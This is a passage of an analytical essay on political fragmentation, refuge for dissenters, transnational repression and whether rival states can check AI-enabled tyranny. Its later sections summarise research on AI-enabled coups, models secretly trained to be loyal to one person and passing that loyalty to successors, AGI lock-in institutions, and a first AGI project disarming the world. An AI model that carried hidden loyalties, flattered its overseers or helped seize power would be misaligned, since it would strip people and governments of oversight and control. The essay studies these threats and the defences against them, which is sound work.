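Historians have developed Gibbon's contrast into an explanation of Europe's later wealth. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), the economic historian Joel Mokyr argued that Europe's rulers often wanted to silence unorthodox thinkers but could not coordinate well enough to do so. A writer in trouble in one state could move to another or publish there. John Locke spent most of the 1680s in the Dutch Republic because he was under suspicion in England. Galileo could not leave house arrest near Florence, but a publisher in Leiden printed his last major book in 1638. Mokyr stressed that fragmentation alone was not enough. Scholars also wrote to each other across borders, at first mostly in Latin, so a thinker in a small state could reach readers all over Europe.

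In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argued that Europe's political division after the fall of Rome made modern economic growth possible. No power ever again ruled most of Europe, so states competed with one another, as did groups within them. This competition also helped dissenters. In 1521 the emperor Charles V declared Martin Luther an outlaw, but the ruler of Saxony hid him in a castle.

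Refuge sometimes failed even in this divided Europe. The theologian Michael Servetus escaped from a Catholic prison in France in 1553, but the authorities in Protestant Geneva arrested him as he travelled through the city and burned him at the stake. Catholics and Calvinists agreed on very little, but both considered denial of the Trinity a capital crime, so leaving Catholic territory for a Calvinist city did not make him safe.

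Losing subjects did not reliably restrain kings either. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in 1685, he also forbade ordinary Protestants to emigrate, but well over 100,000 left anyway, many of them skilled workers. The economist Erik Hornung found that, more than a century later, textile manufacturers were more productive in Prussian towns where more of these refugees had settled. France lost the refugees' skills to its rivals but did not legally recognize Protestants until 1787.

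The individual cases show that escape was possible, but they are weaker evidence of how often it succeeded, because writers who were silenced early are less likely to be remembered than Locke. Comparing civilisations also gives weak evidence, since there are few to compare. Europe was divided for about a thousand years before its science pulled ahead, and India spent long periods divided without a similar result. But many of China's classical schools of philosophy arose when it was divided into warring states, and philosophers travelled between courts in search of patrons. Fragmentation probably helped, but it was not enough on its own.

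*Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018), by the economists Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng, presents a formal model in which the threat of invasion explains why Europe stayed divided and China did not. China faced a severe threat from one direction, the northern steppe, and a single state could meet it with one large army and a capital near the frontier. Europe faced weaker threats from several sides, and an empire with one centre would have struggled to defend every frontier.

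Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama, Youhong Lin and Sng tested a geographical explanation in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023). They divided the map into small cells, each starting as an independent state, and simulated wars between neighbours. Mountains and other obstacles were enough to produce one large state in China and many in Europe. The location of fertile land was also enough by itself, because northern China had a productive core from which a state could conquer the rest. These models explain where fragmentation came from but do not test whether it protected dissenters.

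Ko, Koyama and Sng compared unified China with fragmented Europe. A unified China needed fewer soldiers in peacetime than a collection of rival states would have, so its taxes were lower and its population grew faster. But when its defences failed, the losses were worse. Europe had slower growth but fewer collapses. This resembles Sah's argument that concentrated authority makes results more volatile, except that here the concentrated system did better in normal times.

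Europe's division into many states led to frequent wars. The Thirty Years' War, which began in 1618, killed perhaps a fifth or more of the people in the Holy Roman Empire, and war and persecution created many of the refugees whom other states took in. Military rivalry also improved the weapons with which Europeans conquered people on other continents. China was unified in the nineteenth century, yet the Taiping Rebellion there killed at least 20 million people. But anyone who wants to repeat Europe's experience today has to allow for nuclear weapons, which would make wars between the great powers far more destructive than those Gibbon called "temperate and undecisive contests".

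### Émigré scientists and the Évian conference

In April 1933 the new Nazi government dismissed Jewish scholars from German universities, and many went to the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compares patents by American inventors in the émigré chemists' research fields with patents in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patenting rose by 31% more in the émigrés' fields.

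Émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to boom in America anyway, so the economists also used the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, including those chemists who never reached the United States. They again found a substantial increase. It came mostly from new researchers entering these fields, rather than from established inventors producing more. Some of the newcomers might otherwise have invented things in other fields, so the increase in total American invention may have been smaller. Still, the refuge clearly preserved knowledge that Germany was losing, and that knowledge spread because the émigrés could teach it.

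In July 1938, delegates from 32 countries met at Évian, in France, to discuss Jewish refugees from Germany and Austria. President Roosevelt had called the conference, but he had promised in the invitation that no country would have to admit more people than its existing laws allowed. Many delegates expressed sympathy but said their countries could not take more refugees. The Dominican Republic offered to take up to 100,000, but fewer than a thousand settled there.

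If each of the 32 countries had independently had only a 10% chance of opening its doors, there would have been a 97% chance that at least one did. The refusals were far from independent, because the Depression had left most of these countries with high unemployment, and antisemitism was common in many of them. Each government could also hope that another would take the refugees, just as governments may leave an expensive policy trial to a neighbour. One generous country might not have been enough, since hundreds of thousands of people were trying to leave.

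About 17,000 German and Austrian Jews found safety in Shanghai, largely because nobody there demanded an entry visa. No government had planned this gap in immigration controls, and a single worldwide immigration authority that reflected the attitudes of the delegates at the 1938 Évian Conference would probably have closed it.

After the war, states agreed on the Refugee Convention of 1951, which forbids its members to send refugees back to a place where their lives or freedom would be in danger. The rule does not oblige any state to issue visas to people still at home, but it makes refuges more reliable for those who arrive. A narrow global regime can therefore support the benefits of having many jurisdictions.

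### Repression across borders

Governments also pursue people who have escaped. *Collaboration and Resistance*, a report for the American organisation Freedom House (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026), counts 126 physical attacks, detentions, deportations and similar acts against exiles in 2025. That brings the total since 2014 to 1,375 incidents by at least 54 governments, more than a quarter of the world's states. Freedom House attributes the most incidents in 2025 to China, Vietnam and Russia.

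The yearly figures do not establish that the problem is growing, because one mass deportation can change a year's total considerably. Freedom House's *Mass Incidents Mark Dramatic Year of Transnational Repression* (2025) reports 160 incidents in 2024, a tiny number beside the more than 40 million refugees in the world at the end of that year. But the count omits online threats, and each case can frighten many more people into silence, because governments choose targets who are prominent critics or belong to a group that others are watching.

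Agents sent to kill or kidnap are responsible for only a small share of the 126 incidents. Another 49 were detentions and 48 were unlawful deportations, which usually need the host country's help. In February 2025 Thailand sent 40 Uyghur men to China after holding them for more than ten years, although other countries had offered to take them. Thailand's deputy foreign minister said that returning the men avoided "retaliation from China", as Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan note. Thailand has not joined the Refugee Convention, and its government behaved much like Gibbon's dependent kings. In November 2024 Kenyan officers helped Ugandan agents seize the opposition leader Kizza Besigye in Nairobi. Uganda is now trying him for treason.

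Democracies rarely help foreign security services hunt exiles, but their immigration systems can send exiles back to the governments they fled. In 2025 the United States sent dozens of asylum seekers back to Iran and deported two Russians, a dissident and an army deserter, whom Russia arrested on arrival. Yet Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan credit American authorities with pioneering many of the protections that other democracies have since adopted, so a country that is a good refuge for some people can be dangerous for others. Police protection can work, though few exiles get as much of it as the founder of a Russian prisoners' rights group did in France. In October 2025 French officers moved him between safe houses until they had arrested the men suspected of plotting to kill him.

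Governments can also pursue people abroad through Interpol, an organisation that helps the police of 196 member countries share information but cannot arrest anyone. A member can ask it to issue a Red Notice, a request to police everywhere to find a person and, where local law allows, hold them for extradition. Interpol's constitution forbids political cases, but its reviewers generally assume that a member's request is reasonable. A task force of 45 people checks more than 10,000 Red Notices a year, over 220 per person, as well as less formal requests.

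Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan linked 11 of the incidents in 2025 to Interpol. The extent of abuse is unknown because nobody examines most notices in detail. The law firm GYH (2026) reports that in 2024 Interpol's appeals body found 322 cases in which a country's data broke the rules or the country refused to help check it. Interpol tightened its checks on Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but leaked documents showed that it still approved 90% of Russian requests. About half of the people who complained about such requests succeeded.

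Interpol is a mild example of a global regime that some members have captured for their own ends. It does less harm than it could because each country still decides whether to act on a notice. In 2025 Interpol confirmed that it had issued notices against two Salvadoran human-rights lawyers living in Spain. They had to go through extradition proceedings, but Interpol withdrew the notices and Spain granted both lawyers asylum in 2026. If the notices had been binding warrants, Spain would have had to send the lawyers back.

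### What AI surveillance changes

At the end of the 1980s, East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and roughly twice as many informants, in a country of 16 million people. The police still could not watch everyone. AI systems that transcribe calls, read messages and recognise faces reduce the number of people needed for this work. A government could use these systems to identify citizens who are planning to leave and stop them before they reach the border. About four in five autocracies already restrict their citizens' travel abroad. Better surveillance would make these restrictions harder to evade, and additional refuges would not help people who cannot leave.

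The same tools work against exiles. A government can use AI to translate and read everything its emigrants post, match anonymous writing to known authors, and find relatives at home whom it can threaten. It no longer needs an officer who speaks the exile's language for each case. Exiles can also use AI to publish in several languages, and Interpol could use it to find notices that resemble earlier abusive ones. But the pursuing state has more money than the exiles, and it has power over their relatives at home.

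AI could also weaken the restraint that Montesquieu and Turgot described. A ruler fears emigration because he needs taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If machines did most of that work, he would lose little when people left. He might then open the border, which would save those who left, but he would have no reason to treat those who stayed any better. Potential hosts would also need immigrants' labour less and might admit fewer of them. None of this has happened on a large enough scale to test, and the effect would depend on how much work AI replaces.

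A small state may find it harder to shelter a fugitive if it relies on the pursuing country for its AI. That country could threaten to cut off the models that run the state's hospitals or banks unless it returned the fugitive. A government that depends on several suppliers, or has its own copy of a model, can refuse more easily.

### When a refuge shelters dangerous work

Refuge can also protect criminals. After 1945 Adolf Eichmann, one of the main organisers of the Holocaust, lived in Argentina under a false name until Israeli agents kidnapped him in 1960. Admirable refugees sometimes do dangerous work, so chemistry patents don't fully measure émigré scientists' effect on the world. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists who had found refuge in Britain from the Nazis, calculated that an atomic bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235. Their memorandum persuaded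 the British government to take the bomb seriously. Another refugee, Klaus Fuchs, later worked on the bomb in Britain and America and gave its secrets to the Soviet Union. Most people would still say that Britain was right to admit Frisch and Peierls, especially since Germany might have built the bomb first.

An AI researcher may likewise move abroad because his government has banned his project. If the ban is a mistake, the move preserves useful knowledge. But if the project could let a model design a pathogen, the move may endanger everybody, including the country that banned it. The host government has to decide which case applies, and it may be wrong.

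A host country can refuse to send a researcher home to a government that would mistreat him, while forbidding him to continue the work. Such a ban is practical for training the largest models, which takes huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, but it is much harder to enforce when the work fits on a laptop or in a small laboratory. The approach also fails if the host wants the project to go ahead. The country is then a haven for dangerous development, and its neighbours face the problem of defection.

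Neighbours might respond with a treaty obliging every state to return anyone accused of illegal AI work. Despots could then bring this charge against their critics, as they already do with terrorism. Vietnam brought politically motivated terrorism charges against Y Quynh Bdap, who had co-founded a group defending the rights of the Montagnard minority, and Thailand deported him there in November 2025. Courts would find it harder to judge a charge of training a forbidden model than one of terrorism, because few judges or police officers could assess the evidence.

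The 1970 convention on aircraft hijacking offers a better precedent. A state that finds a suspected hijacker on its territory must either extradite him or put the case to its own prosecutors. A similar rule for dangerous AI work would let a host state try a suspect without handing him to a government that might only want to silence him. It would depend on the host prosecuting honestly, and some guilty people would escape punishment. Prosecution would also come too late if the suspect had already released a dangerous model.

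## Outside powers as a check on AI-enabled tyranny

Most people under a tyrant never manage to leave, so it matters to them whether anything can end or soften the regime. Other countries sometimes do this by invading, by stopping trade, or by being better places to live, which the tyrant's own officials notice. It is less clear that any of this would work against AI-enabled tyranny, in which a person or small group relies on AI for the surveillance, force and administration that once needed many cooperating people.

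### Caplan on why totalitarian regimes ended

The economist Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, asked whether the worst regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived by nature or by luck. He was writing about totalitarian governments, which tried to remake human behaviour, such as Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China. Ordinary authoritarian governments are less ambitious and, as he notes, often last a long time. His argument, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), goes roughly like this:

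1. Poverty and popular anger do not bring down a totalitarian regime while its leaders remain committed to it.
2. Apart from military defeat, such regimes ended because the founder's successors were less committed than he was.
3. The successors lost their commitment largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.
4. A regime can hide that example by cutting itself off, but it then falls behind its neighbours, who may become strong enough to remove it.
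5. A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours, so it would face neither the example nor the competition.
6. A world government that began as a democracy might turn totalitarian.

The history fits Caplan's claim about succession fairly well. Stalin and Mao were safest while their policies were starving millions, and both ruled until they died. Khrushchev then freed most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers return to something close to private farming. By 1985 the Soviet party was running short of dependable men who had served under Stalin, and it chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms went further than he intended. Caplan thinks the party could have prevented this by considering only hardliners. Foreign armies removed Hitler, but Caplan thinks he would have ruled for life if he had started fewer wars.

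The evidence that foreign examples changed the successors' minds is more mixed. Deng toured Japan and Singapore in 1978, just before his main reforms, and a visit to a Houston supermarket in 1989 shook Boris Yeltsin's faith in the Soviet economy. But Stalin's heirs began releasing prisoners within weeks of his death in 1953, when few of them had seen much of the West. They had feared arrest under Stalin, which was reason enough to want less terror. There are also very few cases, and Caplan treats the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one, because each country's fall affected the others.

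North Korea is an awkward case for the claim that neighbours eventually overwhelm an isolated regime. South Korea has become vastly richer, yet the Kim family remains in power. It has Chinese protection and has tested nuclear weapons since 2006. Caplan allows that a hermit state might last for a few generations, so North Korea's survival does not yet contradict him. But he expected neighbours to act once they could do so at little risk, and a nuclear deterrent could keep the regime in place much longer by keeping that risk high.

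He also concedes that foreign examples have much less effect on authoritarian rulers. Many of these rulers provide reasonable prosperity, so their officials can travel abroad and come home only mildly discouraged. Foreign examples would presumably have just as little effect on an AI-enabled tyranny that kept its people comfortable.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected to Caplan's last step, suggesting that a democratic world government might protect people from totalitarianism better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, but that if it went wrong, nobody outside would be left to help. Bostrom also suggested that a breakthrough in AI might let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan thought modern communications made it highly implausible that the first country to make such a breakthrough could keep it to itself for long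 enough. Whether a country could do so is now the main disagreement between people who trust outside powers to prevent a global tyranny and people who do not.

### What the 5% estimate rests on

Caplan estimated a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. He also estimated how particular circumstances would change that figure.

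| Circumstance | Probability of a lasting world tyranny |
|---|---|
| Given only what is known now | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening comes under extensive government regulation | 10% |

These figures are one economist's judgement, informed by a handful of regimes. Caplan admits that he is guessing, but defends the numbers as a way to make disagreements precise. In an Econlib post the same year, he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario.

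The figures are also somewhat inconsistent with Caplan's view, elsewhere in the chapter, that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If a world with one country has a 25% risk and every other kind of world has at least 0.1%, a total of 5% implies that the chance of ending up with one country is at most about 20%. If "likely" means more than an even chance, the total should be at least 12.5%. He may have been thinking of a loose union whose members would still count as separate countries.

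The table doesn't show that unification makes tyranny 250 times more likely. Part of the difference is true by definition, since a single government can hardly rule the world while the number of independent countries stays the same. The 25% would also include any case in which a tyrant conquers everyone, where tyranny causes the unification. Caplan thinks such a conquest is unlikely. Someone who expects AI to make it easier should raise the total risk of tyranny, but attribute a smaller share of it to peaceful unions and treaties.

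### How AI could replace soldiers, officials and successors

Dictators have always needed other people to obey them. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but special forces would not storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Armed robots would obey an order to attack unless someone had designed them to refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could therefore remove one of the main obstacles to seizing power.

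A head of state might have military AI systems built to obey him instead of the law. Someone at an AI company might secretly train a model to be loyal to himself, and that model could pass its loyalty on to later models it helped build. Or a small group might keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack on a scale nobody else could match. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose several defences, including training models to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the best systems.

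Secret loyalties in AI systems are especially worrying for anyone who relies on foreign powers to check tyranny. If ten armies bought systems built on the same compromised model, one person might be able to disable or command all ten.

AI could also let a ruler's aims outlive him, possibly without any human successors. Caplan thought the greatest technological danger was anything that solved the succession problem, and he discussed brain scans, genetic engineering and longer lifespans. He expected better surveillance to matter little, because totalitarian regimes already controlled the public and the main threat to them came from sceptics quietly rising through the party. But an AI system that had read an official's messages for twenty years might find such a sceptic, so Caplan seems to have underestimated the danger of surveillance.

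Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how this might work in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. A ruler could store a detailed record of his aims, and digital error correction would keep the copies identical for as long as somebody maintained them. He could then set up an institution in which AGI systems that shared his aims ran the army, the police and the economy. If later versions of these systems began to drift from those aims, the institution could detect this by comparing them with stored originals, and then restore the originals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

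The argument assumes that people will learn to give an AI system a precise aim and make sure the system keeps it, which nobody can yet do reliably. It also assumes that no outside power destroys the institution. A free and prosperous neighbour might embarrass a human successor into reform, but not an AI system built to keep its aims. A neighbour with a strong enough army could still stop such a system. If Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are right, the outside example becomes much less valuable, and the safeguard depends almost entirely on whether other countries can use force or credibly threaten to.

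Competition may also become a weaker check. Totalitarian governments made terrible mistakes partly because subordinates were afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. An AI adviser has no family or career to protect, although its developers might train it to flatter. AI systems could also keep inventing things in a country where human scientists were too frightened to talk to one another. A closed tyranny might then keep up with its neighbours, as Mao's China could not.

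### One Western AGI project or several

Some AI governance plans would merge all the leading Western AGI efforts into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares this with having several projects. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI.

A single project would have more resources than any of the companies it replaced, and fewer people outside it would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. It would probably also offer the public less access to advanced AI, because it could keep its best models for itself without losing customers to a rival. The US government could work much more closely with one project than with five, so the government and the project would be less able to check each other. According to Forethought, all of this would make a coup easier, especially one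 that relied on secret loyalties.

Careful design could reduce these dangers. The project might train the base model and let many companies adapt it and sell the results, and its charter might forbid it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But a government can repeal such rules, so they are less dependable than the commercial pressure on a company that would go bankrupt if it didn't share its models.

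The main arguments for a single project are that it would reduce racing between Western companies and might be harder to steal from, since there would be fewer security systems to defend. But it would also be a more tempting target, and Forethought could not tell which effect would be larger. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the projects is "probably net bad", because the concentration of power probably outweighs the benefits. That conclusion depends partly on the researchers' estimate that the chance of doom from AI systems with the wrong goals is below 10%, and they say that someone who thinks the danger is greater might reasonably disagree. They also think that how well a project is run matters more than how many projects there are.

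This comparison is mostly about checks inside one country, where one government can give every company the same order. Even if every Western project merged, China's developers would remain outside the US government's reach, leaving at least two independent centres of advanced AI. But a Chinese government that refused to obey an American dictator would not necessarily help the people he ruled.

### How a first AGI project could become a world government

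Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how a world government might arise without a vote or a treaty. Suppose a project builds the first AGI, and its governing board has the final say over how the system behaves. The board uses the AGI to design better AI, which designs better AI in turn, until the project has a system far more capable than any human. If this happens quickly enough, the project could automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a comparable system. It would then rule the world in practice, whatever its legal status. It might choose to give power back, but nobody could force it to.

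The outcome depends on how fast AI improves itself, for how long, and whether it needs help from people outside the project. Forethought cannot say how likely the extreme case is, but cannot rule it out. The note is a work in progress and describes its recommendations as weakly held.

A private company would be the least likely to end up in charge, because its own government could watch it and take it over. Only foreign governments could stop a national project, by threatening war or refusing to supply chipmaking equipment unless they received a copy of the model. An international consortium would be the hardest to stop, because it would have greater military strength, might control the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer powerful countries outside it.

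The note nevertheless recommends a consortium. If one member government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it from inside the consortium. This replaces an outside check with an inside one, so Caplan's objection to a democratic world government applies here too. The recommendation makes more sense if outsiders could not have stopped a national project anyway. If a national project would be too weak to dominate the world, leaving several countries outside may be safer.

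Forethought would restrict the consortium to democracies, with voting power weighted by country. Its reasons include a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents said that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a consortium. Forethought also argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while then including everyone would multiply it by less than a hundred. The point about autocracy is sound, but the comparison makes it too easy to dismiss the billions left out. Their governments would have much more reason to resist the project than governments with a vote in it.

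The voting weights would be fixed in advance so that no member could gain control by rapidly growing its population, for example by creating digital citizens. Over time, fixed weights could give some people far more voting power than others. The note acknowledges this problem but does not solve it. The arrangement would be interim, and members would renegotiate it later.

### How many countries could resist

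A lasting world tyranny is a best-shot risk, so protection against it depends on how many governments can resist it. Most states could do little against a great power today, but nine have nuclear weapons. Others make things that the leading AI powers need. In the Netherlands, for example, ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips.

If each country able to resist had an independent 20% chance of falling to a tyrant or becoming dependent on him, the chance that all of them fell would be 4% with two such countries and about one in two million with nine. If all nine used the same compromised AI model, their risks would no longer be independent, and the chance would be much higher. Still, going from two capable powers to five or six would help much more than adding a hundred states that could not defend themselves.

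Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether one country could gain overwhelming power just by growing faster. When all economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes do not change. But AGI might allow growth to speed up as an economy gets larger, because a country could invest its output in more machines and AI workers, which would produce more output to invest. Davidson models this as *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is a country's initial output, *t* is time and *k* determines how strongly growth depends on size.

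For example, suppose two blocs start with 60% and 40% of world output and grow at 3% and 2% in the first year. After 20 years the larger bloc has 69% of the total, after 30 years it has 86%, and after 33 years it has 98%. Soon afterwards the formula gives infinite output, so it cannot hold for long. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth this much.

Trade among other countries makes it harder for one country to pull ahead. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries trade with each other, they form the larger economy and grow faster. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, since a rise comparable to Britain's during the industrial revolution would bring it to about 70%. The United States and its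 allies together already produce more than half.

No country makes everything it needs. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to reinvent much of the chip industry. Davidson suggests that a country might accept this setback, because a few weeks or months of lower output would matter little in an economy that doubled every year.

Davidson is more persuaded by the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used and improved on training methods that American companies had developed, and a government can take apart a robot that its citizens have bought. American AI companies would also want to sell to foreign factories, which have most of the world's machines and workers, so many of the new robots would be made in Germany or Japan. To prevent this spread, the US government would have to forbid American companies to make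 extremely profitable sales. Davidson considers this most likely if allied democracies jointly try to outgrow authoritarian countries, perhaps by extending today's export controls on chips. It could also happen after a coup, because a small group with obedient AI officials could block sales that private companies wanted to make, and the outside check might then fail when people most needed it.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that there would be less copying than the paper expects, because leaks and spying depend on people who know secrets, and far fewer people would know them once AI systems did the research. The commenter thinks that even a small country could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo. Followers would have a better chance of catching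 up if AI research soon hit a limit while factories still took many years to build.

Epoch AI, which tracks the capabilities of AI models, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It had earlier estimated a gap of three months. So far, this short gap supports Caplan's doubt that anyone could keep a breakthrough to themselves.

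The real gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two, perhaps because developers tune their models to well-known tests. If the same correction applied to Epoch's figure, open models would be seven or eight months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, as of October 2026, open models lag by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which matter more than most to a country defending its networks. All these comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released.

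A lag in months is a poor measure of the gap in power if the pace of research changes. If AI made research ten times faster for the leader alone, the leader would make more than three years of progress at today's speed in four months. A follower with a good model also needs chips to run it. A country that can run ten thousand copies may be nearly helpless against one that can run a hundred million, even if the two models are equally capable. Open models remain available only as long as some developer keeps publishing them, and publishing them also makes them available to terrorists.

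### Surveillance exports and Orwell's three tyrannies

Other countries can supply tyrants as well as threaten them. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after political unrest, that the purchases reduced later unrest, and that the companies that won the contracts went on to develop more software, including for commercial customers.

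These findings count against the idea that repression makes a country fall behind. Police contracts gave Chinese companies money and large amounts of data, so repression and innovation supported each other. Facial recognition may be unusual, because governments are among its biggest customers and hold many of the pictures needed to train it. The companies could also use foreign research and sell abroad, which companies in a hermit state could not do. The study therefore shows that an open autocracy can innovate in a field useful to its police, but it does not show that a closed totalitarian state could innovate across its whole economy.

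*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy facial recognition from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They did not show the same tendency when buying AI from the United States or other advanced technology from China. The purchases coincided with declines in the quality of the buyers' political institutions. The cameras may not have caused those declines, since a government that fears unrest may buy cameras and arrest journalists for the same reason. Still, the findings suggest that tyrannies can learn from each other as easily as democracies can.

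If enough of them did, the world could have many jurisdictions and still offer no better example. George Orwell imagined something like this in *1984*, where three similar tyrannies divide the world and fight a permanent war. Their officials see only poverty and fear abroad, so they have no reason to lose faith. The three states prop each other up, because the war keeps their people loyal and each state has to match only two rivals that are also stagnating.

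Caplan accepts that such a world would be more stable than the one Stalin lived in. He thinks its rulers would have most to fear from secession, because each new country might liberalise. If each tyranny independently had a 90% chance of surviving a century, the chance that all of them survived would be 73% with three tyrannies but only about 0.003% with a hundred. The chance would be much higher if the rulers shared surveillance systems and helped each other put down revolts, because their fates would no longer be independent. Even so, someone who worries about Orwell's scenario has a reason to want more countries, especially ones that differ from each other.

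### Rivalry between states that no longer need their citizens

Caplan thinks competition makes governments treat people better. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that AI could reverse this effect without a coup. States have looked after their citizens partly because they needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which is also why rulers have feared emigration. Mass armies, for example, helped widen voting rights in several countries.

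If AI systems did most of the work and the fighting, money spent on schools and pensions would no longer make a state much stronger. A government could spend that money on chips and power stations instead. Its rivals would then have to do the same or fall behind, even if their leaders would rather not. Each decision might look reasonable, and no one would have to want the result. Citizens might keep their right to vote for a while, but they would lose the power to strike, refuse to fight or withhold taxes the state depended on.

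Oil-rich states offer a partial comparison. Many of their governments live on oil revenue instead of taxes, and political scientists have often blamed this for their lack of democracy. Norway avoided this outcome. It was already a well-established democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and its voters kept control of the money. Citizens may similarly need firm legal control over the wealth from AI before their government stops needing their labour. But Norway also had powerful allies. A country that had to match a hostile rival's military spending might find it harder to keep giving the money to its citizens.

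Competition would push every state the same way, so having more states would not help. This is a strong objection to relying on rivalry, but it does not show that a world government would treat people better. Without rivals, such a government would be freer to be generous, but it would need its citizens no more than competing states did, and nobody outside could make it listen to them. The argument supports agreements that limit military competition more clearly than it supports putting one authority in charge.

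### The danger of war

Outside powers have sometimes removed terrible regimes. Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge in January 1979, after the regime had killed up to a quarter of Cambodia's population in less than four years. Tanzania drove Idi Amin out of Uganda a few months later. Both regimes had attacked the country that later removed them. China and several Western governments then supported the Khmer Rouge's claim to Cambodia's seat at the United Nations, because they disliked Vietnam and its Soviet ally more. Governments rarely go to war just to free another country's people, and a tyrant who doesn't attack his neighbours can usually expect them not to invade.

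An AI project that threatened to dominate the world would give outside powers a stronger motive to intervene. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) argues that rival states would sabotage such a project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres, and that expecting this could deter everyone from trying. But the rivals would have to notice the project in time. They might also attack a harmless project, or make things worse by attacking. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein began a larger and better hidden programme to build a nuclear weapon.

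Great powers could also start a nuclear war. If their rivalry adds a 1% chance of nuclear war each century, the added risk over a thousand years is nearly 10%, about twice Caplan's estimate for a lasting world tyranny. The two disasters are not equally bad, and survivors of a nuclear war might rebuild, so the comparison does not settle whether a world government would be worth the risk. But anyone who defends a world of many states has to count both the protection they give against tyranny and the wars they might fight.

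The threat of war can even help a tyrant. In a comment on Caplan's early summary of his argument on Econlib (2005), Herb Kahler pointed out that would-be dictators use foreign enemies to justify extraordinary powers, and that a world government would have no foreign enemies to blame. But Caplan warns that any movement convinced of a grave danger may demand such powers, and a world government could still cite terrorism, the climate or AI itself as an emergency.

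Forethought expects that countries shut out of a leading AGI project might attack it, steal its model or cut corners on safety to catch up. Its note therefore recommends giving them a large share of the benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. The assurances are harder to provide than the benefits, because a promise to respect sovereignty is worth little once nobody can punish the project for breaking it. So excluded countries would have reason to demand something the project could not easily take back, such as their own copies of the model and the chips to run them.

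## Defection and the risks that diversity makes worse

If every country had its own copy of a powerful AI model, no ruler could easily dominate the others, but any ruler could misuse their copy. A jurisdiction defects when it refuses or breaks a restriction that the others keep. Defection matters most for weakest-link risks, which grow with the number of jurisdictions.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

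Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, and people cannot un-invent a technology once they have it.

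Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, and no government could have removed all the glass from circulation. Among billions of people, a few hundred would probably have been vengeful, greedy or deluded enough to destroy a city.

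Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a crime, the world cannot reliably solve its coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

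| Danger | Example | What might prevent it |
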